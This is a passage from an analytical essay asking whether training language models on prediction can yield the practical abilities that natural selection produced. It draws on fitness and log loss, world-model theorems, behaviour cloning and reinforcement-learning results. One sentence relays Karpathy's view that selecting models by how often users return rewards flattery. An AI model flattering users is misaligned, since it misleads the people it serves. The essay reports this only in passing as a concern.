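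The principle seems too strong as an account of how practical ability evolves. If the payoff depends only on the environment, a type can leave more offspring than its rivals in every environment only by giving every environment a higher probability than they do, which is impossible because the probabilities add up to one. Yet strong roots or skilful hands may help in every kind of year. In the wet-and-dry example, a mutation that lets each survivor raise three offspring instead of two adds log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits, to growth in each generation. That is twice what the lineage gains by replacing even bets with matched ones, and it comes without any improvement in forecasting the weather. The log loss has no such term, so a model can reduce its loss on the next word only by giving that word a higher probability.

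### Where the agreement breaks

The identity becomes less useful once a badly matched organism can survive. Suppose a mismatched plant leaves one offspring instead of none, while a matched plant still leaves two. Each plant now acts like a bet with two thirds on the kind of year it is prepared for and one third on the other. No combination of plants can put more than two thirds on wet years, so if more than two thirds of years are wet, a lineage does best by preparing every member for a wet year.

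A sign that moves the chance of a wet year from 80% to either 70% or 90%, with each equally likely, reduces a forecaster's average log loss by 0.047 bits. It doesn't help the plants, because they should prepare for a wet year either way. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that the value of a sign to a lineage never exceeds its information in bits, but it can be much lower. Their example is the time of sunrise on Mars, which can carry as many bits as the time of sunrise on Earth but matters to almost no species here.

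The two objectives also agree only when all members of a lineage face the same conditions. If each seed falls in its own patch of ground, and each patch is independently wet with a probability of 80%, some patches are wet every year and no single drought can destroy the lineage. Growth then depends on the arithmetic mean number of offspring, a result that *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) credits to Lewontin and Cohen (1969). The lineage that always prepares for wet ground now grows at log₂ 1.6, or 0.678 bits, while the 80–20 lineage grows at log₂ 1.36, or 0.444 bits. The best behaviour depends only on which condition is more likely, so estimates of 51% and 99% would lead to the same behaviour, although the difference between them would matter a great deal to a forecaster.

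Most organisms face both shared and individual risks. A drought affects every plant in a valley, whereas a falling branch kills one. According to the 2021 paper, the fastest-growing population is one whose members are neutral towards individual risks but differ in how much they avoid shared ones.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Suppose that a rustle in the grass comes from a tiger 5% of the time, that the energy used in running away reduces an animal's expected offspring by 1%, and that staying near a tiger is fatal half the time. Running is better whenever the chance of a tiger is above 2%, so the animal should run even though the rustle is 95% likely to be harmless. A comment on Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, describes an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal survives more often because it sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet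 away. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, argue that organisms selected for fitness can act as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are.

But an accurate forecast doesn't cause this problem. An animal that correctly put the chance of a tiger at 5%, and separately took account of the harm a tiger does, would also run. The two objectives conflict over errors of this kind when one representation has to cover both the chance and the harm, or when a brain doesn't have room for everything a full forecast would need.

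### Room for one feature

As Kulveit's point about limited resources suggests, the conflict is easiest to see in a system with very little capacity. Suppose a system goes through a series of scenes and can track only one feature of each. Every scene has a coin on the ground that is equally likely to show heads or tails, and nothing depends on which side shows. One scene in a hundred also has a hiding place that contains a predator half the time, and a mark on the ground shows whether the predator is there. An animal that can't read the mark walks on, and dies if the predator is there.

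A predictor has to forecast everything in the scene. Tracking the coin reduces its loss by 1 bit per scene. Reading the mark reduces its loss by 1 bit in one scene out of a hundred, an average of 0.01 bits per scene. The predictor should therefore use its one feature to track the coin, since over 1,000 scenes ignoring the mark adds 10 bits to its loss, while ignoring the coin would add 1,000.

An animal that made the same choice would have a probability of 0.995 of surviving each scene, and 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of surviving all 1,000. These predators never kill an animal that reads the mark. Selection therefore favors reading the mark, even though it reduces the predictor's loss by only a hundredth as much as the other feature does.

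With room for two features, the predictor learns both and the conflict disappears. In general, a predictor first learns the features that save the most bits, so it learns the mark once it has enough capacity. If the nth most useful feature saves 1/n bits per scene, a feature that saves 0.01 bits ranks hundredth. If the nth feature instead saves 1/√n bits, a feature that saves 0.01 bits ranks ten-thousandth. The capacity needed to learn the mark therefore depends on how many other regularities there are to learn, and ordinary text contains very many.

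The animal, by contrast, has no reason to track the coin even if it has the capacity, and a bigger brain uses more energy. As capacity grows, the predictor's abilities come to include the animal's, but not the reverse. This applies only to what appears in the training data, because a predictor can't learn to read a mark it never sees, however much capacity it has.

The scenes in a language model's training data differ from those in this example because people choose what to write down. They leave out most coins on the ground, and they write about tigers far more often than they meet them. If the dangerous places appeared in a tenth of written scenes and the coins in a twentieth, the predictor would learn to read the mark first. Human interests therefore bring the two objectives closer together, although the internet also contains plenty of text with patterns that don't matter for survival.

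### Models that keep only what affects decisions

Engineers face the same conflict in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns a model of how its surroundings respond and uses it to choose actions. They usually train the model to predict the next state and hope that better prediction will lead to better control. Lambert and colleagues (2020) called this problem objective mismatch. In simulated control tasks, they found that more accurate models didn't always earn the controller more reward. They also changed a model so that it predicted about as well as before but led to much worse control. One remedy they tried was to give more weight in training to data close to the best sequence of actions. In the one-feature example, counting each error about the predator more than 100 times would likewise favor the mark, which would then save more weighted bits than the coin.

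A more radical approach is to drop the requirement that the model predict everything. Grimm and colleagues (2020) call a model value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the right answers for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function v estimates how much reward will follow from each state. For every policy in the set, every v in the set and every starting state, the model must satisfy

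average of r + γv(s′) in the model = average of r + γv(s′) in the environment.

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model that leaves out the coin passes this test if the policies and value functions ignore the coin. Grimm and colleagues found that, when a model's capacity was limited, training it for value equivalence could give better results than training it to predict. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) is a well-known system of this kind. Its internal model predicts rewards, the value of positions and which moves to consider, without having to reconstruct the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go.

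Grimm and colleagues also proved that fewer and fewer models pass as the set gains policies and value functions. If the set contains all of them, only a perfect description of the environment passes. By the same argument, an agent that might one day have to bet on the coin needs to know which side is up. A system can ignore less of the world when it has more purposes to serve, so the two objectives come closer together as the number of purposes grows, as well as when capacity grows.

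### Whether selection favours accurate perception

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, argues that evolution has given us perceptions that are useful rather than true, just as icons on a computer screen are useful without resembling the circuits behind them. His group formalised part of the argument as a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017), which compares two strategies for choosing between options based on what an organism perceives. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each perception and picks the option whose state has the higher payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy picks the option with the higher expected payoff.

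Suppose an animal chooses between two feeding grounds. Given what it sees, the first has a 40% chance of being in a state worth 5 units of food and a 30% chance of being in each of two states worth nothing. The second is certain to be worth 4 units. The truth strategy chooses the first ground, because its most probable state is worth 5, and gets 2 units on average. The fitness-only strategy chooses the second and gets 4. For an organism with n possible perceptions, the theorem gives a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1) that fitness-only strictly dominates truth, averaged over all possible ways of assigning payoffs to states. That is at least 78% for ten perceptions and 98% for a hundred.

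The truth strategy in the theorem is weak because it keeps only the most probable state. Log loss would reward a predictor for learning all three probabilities, and anyone who had them could work out that the first ground is worth 2 units. So the theorem counts against forecasting a single state, but doesn't show that accurate probabilities are worse than a direct estimate of payoff. It still favours the direct estimate when an organism can't store all the probabilities. The theorem also averages over all possible payoffs, including cases where neighbouring states have unrelated payoffs, whereas in nature slightly different amounts of water usually have similar effects.

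The philosopher Manolo Martínez (2019) argued that Hoffman's conclusion holds only for very simple organisms that respond to one cue at a time. He showed that if an organism has to combine information from several sources to find out what is useful, the best way can be to build a picture of how things objectively are and work out their usefulness from that. Berke and colleagues (2022) ran evolutionary simulations in which the organisms' needs changed while their perceptual system stayed the same. Accurate perception tended to win as the number of needs grew.

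For example, an animal that only drinks from ponds, and can reach the water safely only when the level is medium, loses nothing if low and high water look the same to it. If it also has to wade across, low water is safe and high water may drown it, so it needs to tell all three levels apart. Each additional need leaves fewer distinctions that the animal can ignore without harm, which is the informal version of Grimm and colleagues' result. But none of these arguments implies that selection would make perception accurate about things that don't affect the animal's survival or reproduction, such as the time of sunrise on Mars.

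### Whether the threat of death makes animals general

Karpathy's November 2025 post *The space of minds* gives another reason why animals might become more general than language models. Animals must cope with many tasks and with other animals that are trying to defeat them, in a world where "failing at any task means death". A language model survives its failures, so in his view training puts less pressure on it to overcome them. His example is a model that can't count the letters in "strawberry".

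Multiplying survival probabilities puts pressure on an animal's weakest ability, and the log loss works in the same way, as the comparison with Grimmer's model of childhood showed. If an animal has to pass ten life-or-death tests, with a 99% chance of passing each of nine and a 50% chance of passing the tenth, raising the 50% to 60% improves its chance of surviving them all by a fifth. Raising one of the others to 100% improves it by only 1%. Similarly, raising the probability of a token that occurs from 0.5 to 0.6 saves 0.26 bits, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 saves only 0.014 bits. Ruling out a token that then occurs gives an infinite loss, just as having no chance of passing one test gives the animal no chance of surviving them all.

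Prediction doesn't obviously penalise a single failure less than natural selection does. In the one-feature example, ignoring the mark multiplies an animal's chance of survival by 0.995 per scene, a loss of 0.0072 bits, while the predictor loses 0.01 bits. But the predictor also has to learn things that don't affect survival. Over 1,000 scenes, the animal loses 7.2 bits by ignoring the mark, which leaves about one animal in 150 alive, and nothing by ignoring the coin. The predictor loses 10 bits by ignoring the mark and 1,000 by ignoring the coin. Training on prediction penalises mistakes whether or not they are dangerous, and far more of them are harmless.

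Karpathy's premise is also too strong as a description of animals. Lions survive even though most of their hunts fail, and young mammals make many mistakes while their parents feed and protect them. If every failure were fatal, no animal could learn by trial and error. Selection also doesn't always produce generalists. Giant pandas live almost entirely on bamboo, so they can survive without being able to hunt.

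People also make elementary mistakes in prediction. When asked to guess the tosses of a biased coin that lands heads 75% of the time, many guess heads about 75% of the time. They are right 62.5% of the time, but would be right 75% of the time if they always guessed heads. Brennan and Lo report that researchers have seen the same behaviour in ants, bees, fish and pigeons. They suggest that selection favoured it, despite its lower accuracy in such experiments, because ancestral populations faced shared risks like the rain in their simulation.

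The letter-counting example has an additional explanation, since a language model receives tokens and has no direct access to the letters. Current models' measured abilities are uneven in many other ways, but this alone doesn't show that small penalties for failure are the cause.

Karpathy's argument is strongest on opponents, which can adapt to exploit a weakness. Suppose an animal can't see predators approaching from behind, and only 1% of attacks come from there at first. Predators that attack from behind will eat more often, so through learning or selection, a larger share of attacks will come from that direction. A weakness that hardly mattered can become the main cause of death. By contrast, the text used in pretraining is fixed, so a type of question that the model gets wrong stays as rare as it was and adds as little to the total loss. People who use a finished model look for questions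 it gets wrong, and Karpathy writes that companies increasingly select models by how many users come back each day. This pressure begins only after pretraining, and it also rewards whatever keeps users coming back, which he thinks includes flattery.

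## Whether a good predictor can act well

An animal's behaviour partly determines what it will face next, and the animal bears the consequences. A base model is trained on a record of what people did, measured and wrote, and its predictions during training do not affect the text it sees next. Most of the abilities that natural selection produced are abilities to act, so it matters whether accurate prediction gives a system what it needs to act well.

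### From prediction to action

In theory, an ideal predictor needs only one addition to become a general agent, which is a rule for choosing actions by their predicted results. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, added such a rule to Solomonoff prediction. His agent, AIXI, works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It treats a computer program as a possible environment if the program would have returned exactly the observations and rewards so far in reply to the actions so far. For any plan p, it then works out

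Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q).

The sum runs over all programs q that still fit, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(p, q) is the total reward plan p would collect in q up to a fixed time. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest sum, receives the result and plans again.

Suppose two programs, one 10 bits long and the other 12, fit everything AIXI has observed so far. The shorter one has four times the weight. In the shorter program, a left lever gives a reward of 5 and a right lever gives 3. In the longer one, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives 10. The weighted averages are 4 for the left lever and 4.4 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever, even though the left one gives more in the more likely environment. An animal weighs probabilities and stakes in the same way when it runs from a rustle that is probably not a tiger.

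No computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that none can run Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter also describes a computable version that does at least as well as any program of length l that takes time t, but it takes time of the order of t × 2ˡ. He offers AIXI mainly as a definition of the problem. He points out that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to state precisely.

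An agent also has a much weaker guarantee than Solomonoff's predictor, whose total extra loss is limited by the length of the program that generates the text. If a door opens only to one 40-bit code, a predictor that watches people open it loses about 40 bits the first time and almost nothing afterwards. An agent that has to find the code by trial and error may need about a trillion attempts. Hutter uses a similar example to show that the complexity of the environment alone gives no useful limit on an agent's errors.

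In another of Hutter's examples, an agent must choose between two first actions with no way to tell them apart. One leads to reward forever and the other to none. No single agent can do well both in this world and in the version where the other action is rewarded. A lineage can do well in both if half of its members take each action, which is the same hedge that desert plants make against drought. Hutter calls an environment passive if the agent's output doesn't influence it, and he expects the strong guarantee to hold there. Pretraining is passive, but operating a computer is not.

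Developers can also leave out the planner and have the model predict what a competent actor would do. A program gives the model a transcript that describes a skilled system administrator and a broken server, runs the command the model predicts next, adds the output to the transcript, and repeats. A perfect predictor would issue the commands that skilled administrators issue in that position. Prompting a chess model with "White wins" works on the same principle. With or without a planner, though, the system relies on predictions about actions it chooses itself, after learning to predict from a record of other people's choices.

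### Cause and correlation

A hospital's records can be completely accurate and still mislead anyone who wants to know whether to treat a patient. Suppose that half of the patients are severely ill, and that doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. For 1,000 patients, the recoveries are:

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 180 of 450 (40%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 225 of 500 (45%) |
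| Untreated | 10 of 50 (20%) | 315 of 450 (70%) | 325 of 500 (65%) |

Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in each severity group. Yet treated patients recover less often overall, because most of them were severely ill before treatment. If the notes leave out severity, a model minimizes log loss by predicting a 45% chance of recovery for a treated patient and 65% for an untreated one.

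A planner trained on these notes could predict them perfectly and still do worse than the doctors, whose patients recover 55% of the time. If it took the two percentages as the effects of its own choices, it would treat nobody, and 45% of its patients would recover. A system that copied the doctors would match their 55%, and one that correctly estimated the effect of treatment would treat everybody and reach 65%.

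More data of the same kind wouldn't help. In a different hospital, severity might make no difference, doctors might treat half of the patients at random, and treatment might lower recovery from 65% to 45%. Its notes would contain the same frequencies as the first hospital's, so a model would have the same loss on both sets and couldn't tell the hospitals apart. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite a general theorem that observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about what an intervention would do.

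Natural selection avoids this mistake. A mutation that makes animals eat a medicinal leaf whenever they are ill arises independently of how ill its carriers will be. With the numbers in the table, 65% of carriers recover, compared with 45% of animals that never eat the leaf, so the mutation spreads. Iacovacci treats each mutation as a small experiment in this sense. An individual animal can also experiment by sometimes eating the leaf and sometimes not.

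Defenders of language models can reply that people write down more than the bare record. Many notes mention severity, and a model that sees it can lower its loss by predicting recovery rates of 40% with treatment and 20% without for severe cases, and 90% and 70% for mild ones. People also publish the results of randomized trials. Such a trial would find 65% recovery with treatment and 45% without, and a model that predicts its results section well has learned the effect of an action it never took. Textbooks explain why doctors' records mislead, and a model also lowers its log loss by predicting that explanation.

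I think this reply succeeds for medicine, where people have reported many trials. It is weaker where nobody has run an experiment, or where the deciding factor was not written down, such as how pale a patient looked. A model may also have learned the right answer and not give it. If a developer's prompt looks like a page of hospital notes, the most accurate continuation is what doctors usually write in such notes, even if trial results support a different treatment.

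### Situations outside the training data

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the preceding text, which some author wrote. When the finished model writes or acts by itself, it continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Roboticists met this problem in behaviour cloning, which trains machines to copy an expert's recorded actions. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver gets almost no examples of a car that is already half off the road.

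Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting errors can compound. Suppose a learner differs from the expert with average probability ε in situations the expert encounters, and each step of a task carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The learner has T chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it may keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps.

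*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports an example by Kääriäinen that is close to language modelling. A learner trains to predict the next output in a sequence from the correct previous output, then has to continue the sequence from its own outputs. If its error rate is 0.1%, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

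The extra cost grows much more slowly if mistakes can be corrected. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it gets itself into, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 2, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1%, this bound is 2, whereas the T²ε bound is 1,000. But copying an expert's recordings doesn't ensure a low error rate in the learner's own situations.

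A learner trained to predict an expert's actions can end up in situations that the expert's examples don't cover. DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, addresses this by letting the learner act and asking the expert what they would have done at each point. The learner then trains again with these new examples added, and the process repeats. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. The problem doesn't arise in natural selection, because an animal's fitness depends on how it behaves in the situations that its own behaviour leads to.

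Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that copying can work better than the T²ε bound suggests. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner chooses among N candidate rules that include the expert's, and that one rule covers every step. If the learner minimises log loss on n demonstrations, its shortfall is at most about R × ln N / n, where R is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task affects this bound only through R. With a million candidate rules and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound is about 1.4% of R, up to a constant factor. A longer demonstration gives the learner more steps at which to detect a wrong rule, which makes up for the additional chances to make a mistake.

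Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. Simplified experiments on generating language gave broadly similar but less clear results. The favourable case doesn't describe human writers very well, though, because people in the same situation do different things. They also prove that when the expert's actions vary and the total reward can grow with the length of the task, quadratic growth in the shortfall can be unavoidable unless mistakes can be corrected.

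Text contains many corrections. People post error messages with the fixes that worked, and they describe wrong turns in their proofs. A model trained to predict such pages has examples of recovery that a recording of a flawless driver lacks. It may still make mistakes that no person would make or write about. Karpathy told Patel that agents are not very good at going beyond the kinds of data that exist on the internet. Reinforcement learning addresses the problem directly because it trains a system in the situations that the system itself reaches.

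### What people say and what happens

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, while a model of the world has to predict what will happen. He also argued that a language model has no goal that would make one answer better than another, and that it doesn't change when something unexpected happens.

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, proposed an alternative the same year in an essay called *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that learning from human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that further progress will come from agents that learn mostly from their own interactions. They think the reward should come from the results of an action, not from a person's opinion of it beforehand. For example, the reward for a cake recipe should come from people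 who have eaten the cake, not from someone who has only read the recipe.

Silver and Sutton also point out that a system trained on the reasoning of people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have had to test its ideas against the world to learn they were wrong. Their main evidence is AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematical proof system, which began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program. Proof checking, like scoring a game of Go, gives quick and certain results, so AlphaProof is weaker evidence about tasks with slow or ambiguous results.

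One reply builds on Nardo's point that text also records things people only observed. Suppose a folk remedy works for 30% of patients, but 80% of the forum posts about it are favourable. A perfect predictor would give a probability of 0.8 to a favourable forum post and 0.3 to a recovery in a clinic's case notes, and the log loss rewards it for learning both numbers. Sutton's distinction therefore separates two kinds of document, and a single model can learn to predict both. But, as with the hospital notes, a model in use may draw on the wrong kind.

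Sutton's point about unexpected events applies to a finished model's weights, but not to its prompt. When an agent runs a test that fails, the error message enters its prompt and affects its next prediction, though this in-context learning is temporary.

Karpathy questions the comparison with animals, partly because animals inherit abilities. He also thinks that animals use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and that people hardly use it to solve problems. If he is right, the human abilities that language models most resemble don't come from trial and error with rewards. Part of Sutton's case would still hold, because people check their ideas by watching what happens next, whether or not a reward follows.

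The objection is hardest to answer for skills that leave little trace in writing. A mechanic learns by feel how far a seized bolt will turn before it breaks. A manual might advise turning it gently, and a model could predict that sentence perfectly without learning how much force to use.

### Forecasting a person and copying one

Byrnes makes a related distinction between predictive and imitative learning. Pretraining a language model on the words X in context Y makes it more likely to produce X in context Y. A person doesn't learn this way. When Alice hears Bob say something odd, she may learn that Bob tends to say such things, but she doesn't start saying them, and she may ask him what he means. Byrnes thinks that knowing what Bob would say helps Alice, whereas a reflex to repeat it would interfere with her learning.

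A language model's probabilities are its forecast in training, and the same probabilities determine its behaviour in use. At the hospital in the table, Alice could forecast that a doctor will treat only half of the patients and still decide to treat them all. A system that just does what it forecasts would treat half. To treat more, it needs something besides the forecast, such as a planner, a prompt that describes a better doctor, or further training on results.

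One critic replied to Byrnes that people also learn by imitation, and that models learn something broader than a reflex, since training on strangers' code makes a model better at many other kinds of programming. The reflex also depends on context, so a model that has learned who is speaking can predict Bob's odd remark after Bob's name without producing it elsewhere. Byrnes's contrast is strongest when the context doesn't show who the speaker is or whether the speaker is any good.

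Christiano asks whether a model does its most useful reasoning in order to predict what a person would write, or by predicting the reasoning a person would write. In his example, the outcome of a news story is unknown, and a user can ask the model to predict it directly or to predict what a person would write while thinking it through step by step. If the written reasoning leads to better answers, then some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when a person takes them.

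Christiano thinks that predicting an answer directly and reasoning in written steps each have advantages. A direct prediction can use tacit knowledge of news stories that no person has, but he thinks written steps are the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable tasks. Consistent with this, writing out an intermediate step helped the small models that Abreu and colleagues trained to combine facts. Kulveit adds that the easiest way to predict a person's systematic mistakes is often to run the process that produces them, so a model that copies a person's reasoning can copy the mistakes too.

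How far training on prediction can go depends partly on where the model's abilities come from. Abilities that come from copying steps require people to have written those steps down, and errors can compound over a long chain of steps. Abilities that the model uses to make its direct predictions don't depend on anyone's written method, but gradient descent has to find them. Christiano expects a near-perfect predictor to be intelligent in its own right, with little use for copying. He also expects AI to transform the world well before any system gets that good at prediction, so he regards how much each route contributes as an empirical question.

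### What a capable agent must have learned

Several theorems instead infer an ability to predict from competent action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The theorem assumes that on any goal of depth n or less, the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible rate by at most a fraction δ.

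The proof recovers the agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. The agent must choose between two first moves. One commits it to pushing the door 100 times and seeing it open at most k times, and the other commits it to seeing the door open more than k times. An agent that always picks the more likely outcome will choose "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onwards. An observer can see where the choice changes and infer that the door opens about 70% of the time, without looking inside the agent.

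For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues show that the error of the extracted estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a transition has probability 0.7, an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 100 gives an estimate of that probability within about 0.07. For goals of depth 10,000, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate still gives an estimate within about 0.02. In a test environment with 20 states and five actions, the estimates were accurate even when agents failed completely at some goals, as long as their average performance on long goals was good.

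The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the state in full and never acts at random. It allows large relative errors in the probabilities of rare events. It doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the environment's probabilities can be inferred from the behaviour of such an agent, even an optimal one. They also stress that the theorem establishes only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

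Two later papers relax these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments that agents see only in part and to agents that choose at random, though the proof for the latter needs δ to be below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. Suppose an agent chooses between branches that succeed 70% and 30% of the time. If its success rate is 5% below the best possible rate, it chooses the worse branch only 8.75% of the time, so its choices still show which branch is better.

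Nayebi also shows the limits of this kind of inference. We can infer the effects of an agent's actions from its competence, but generally not, for example, what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. An agent also need not learn a distinction that its goals never test.

Richens and Everitt's theorem about causes applies directly to the hospital. They consider an agent that makes one decision, which doesn't alter the environment, and suppose that it still decides well after any outside change to any variable, provided it knows what the change was. For almost all such problems, the agent's decisions are enough to identify the whole causal structure behind the outcome. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment, and who has to adjust without a period of trial and error.

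A predictor that had learned only the hospital's notes would fail this test. If the hospital started to assign treatment at random, 65% of treated patients and 45% of untreated ones would recover. The predictor would still expect 45% and 65%, so its prediction gap would rise from zero to about 0.12 bits per patient. However, Richens and Everitt's condition is very demanding, and no person is robust to every possible change. They also point out that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't help if other models fit the training data equally well.

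These results support part of the case for prediction. A system can't become a competent general agent without learning, in some form, what its actions will do, so knowledge of that kind from pretraining isn't wasted. In principle, such knowledge is also sufficient, because Richens and Everitt prove that a good enough causal model determines good decisions. But a system with a world model may still act incompetently, because working out those decisions can take a great deal of computation. The proof that general agents contain world models doesn't rule this out.

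Richens and colleagues also apply their theorem to evolution. The goals in their proof are simple either-or choices for a single animal finding its way around. If a wrong choice could be fatal, so that an animal had to choose correctly the first time, selection would favour an accurate world model even without unusual social or environmental pressures. That would explain why selection can produce general predictive ability, but not why it did so in so few species. Most animals need to reach only a narrow range of goals, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

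## What trained systems show about the source of practical ability

An agent that can repair software has usually been pretrained on text and then trained with reinforcement learning on results, so its success doesn't show which stage supplied the ability. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of the two stages by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, by training agents that never see text, and by examining what a network learns internally from prediction alone. Most of this evidence is confounded because the people who wrote the training text had evolved brains and had acted in the world. A model that solves a problem after pretraining alone may therefore be reproducing abilities that natural selection helped to produce.

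### Repeated attempts by base models

The best-known model to go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, from 15.6% to 71.0% without giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model could already solve some of the problems before this training, so it may have learned to use its old methods more often, or it may have learned new ones.

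Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving each model many attempts at every problem. Success on a single attempt measures how reliable a model is. Success on at least one of 256 attempts is a rough measure of which problems it can solve at all. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems, with a reward for each correct answer. They then tested it on 821 other problems:

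| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve given many attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and in programming and visual reasoning. Given many attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

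Some of the models' correct answers could be guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On the AIME, the base model had produced at least one valid solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. The pattern was similar in programming, where guessing almost never works because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

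*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the narrowing. It treats RLVR (reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check) as a shift of probability among methods that the model uses on many problems. It proves that once methods specialise, any update that raises the average success rate on one attempt must lower that rate on some problem. For example, suppose that one method solves 70% of problems and another solves only the remaining 30%. A model that picks each method half the time solves 50% of problems on one attempt and nearly all of them within 64 attempts. If training raises the share of the more useful method to 99%, the model solves about 70% on one attempt but only 84% within 64, because it rarely tries the other method.

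Training also has trouble finding new methods. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why with GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores attempt i by

(rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

Here rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average reward, and σ is the spread of its rewards (the program adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the weight update. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 99.2% of the time. The model would still solve the problem within 256 attempts 23% of the time, so training can gain almost nothing from a problem the model is able to solve. The reward landscape is flat in the same way in Christiano's encrypted game.

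Even when some attempts succeed, a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per attempt. Yue and colleagues trained on 128 problems per step, with eight attempts at each, so 450 steps supplied at most 460,800 bits, or about 58 kilobytes. That is roughly nine times what Kimura's rate implies for natural selection since our split from chimpanzees, but tiny compared with the text used in pretraining. So little feedback probably could not teach a model mathematics from nothing, but it could be enough to teach it which of its existing methods to use.

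### Getting more from a base model without training it

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's most likely solutions even more likely, better sampling from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) using power sampling, which aims to choose each complete answer with a probability proportional to the fourth power of its probability under the base model.

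Lowering the temperature does something similar, but only one token at a time. For example, a model might give a probability of 40% to one answer that begins with "First" and 30% to each of two answers that begin with "Suppose". A temperature of 0.25 raises the probability of starting with "Suppose" from 60% to about 84%. Power sampling compares whole answers, so it chooses the answer that begins with "First" 61% of the time.

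No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du's method approximates this. It writes a block of text, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule based on the probabilities the base model assigns to both versions. This uses about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight base model whose pretraining included extra mathematics. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

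| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

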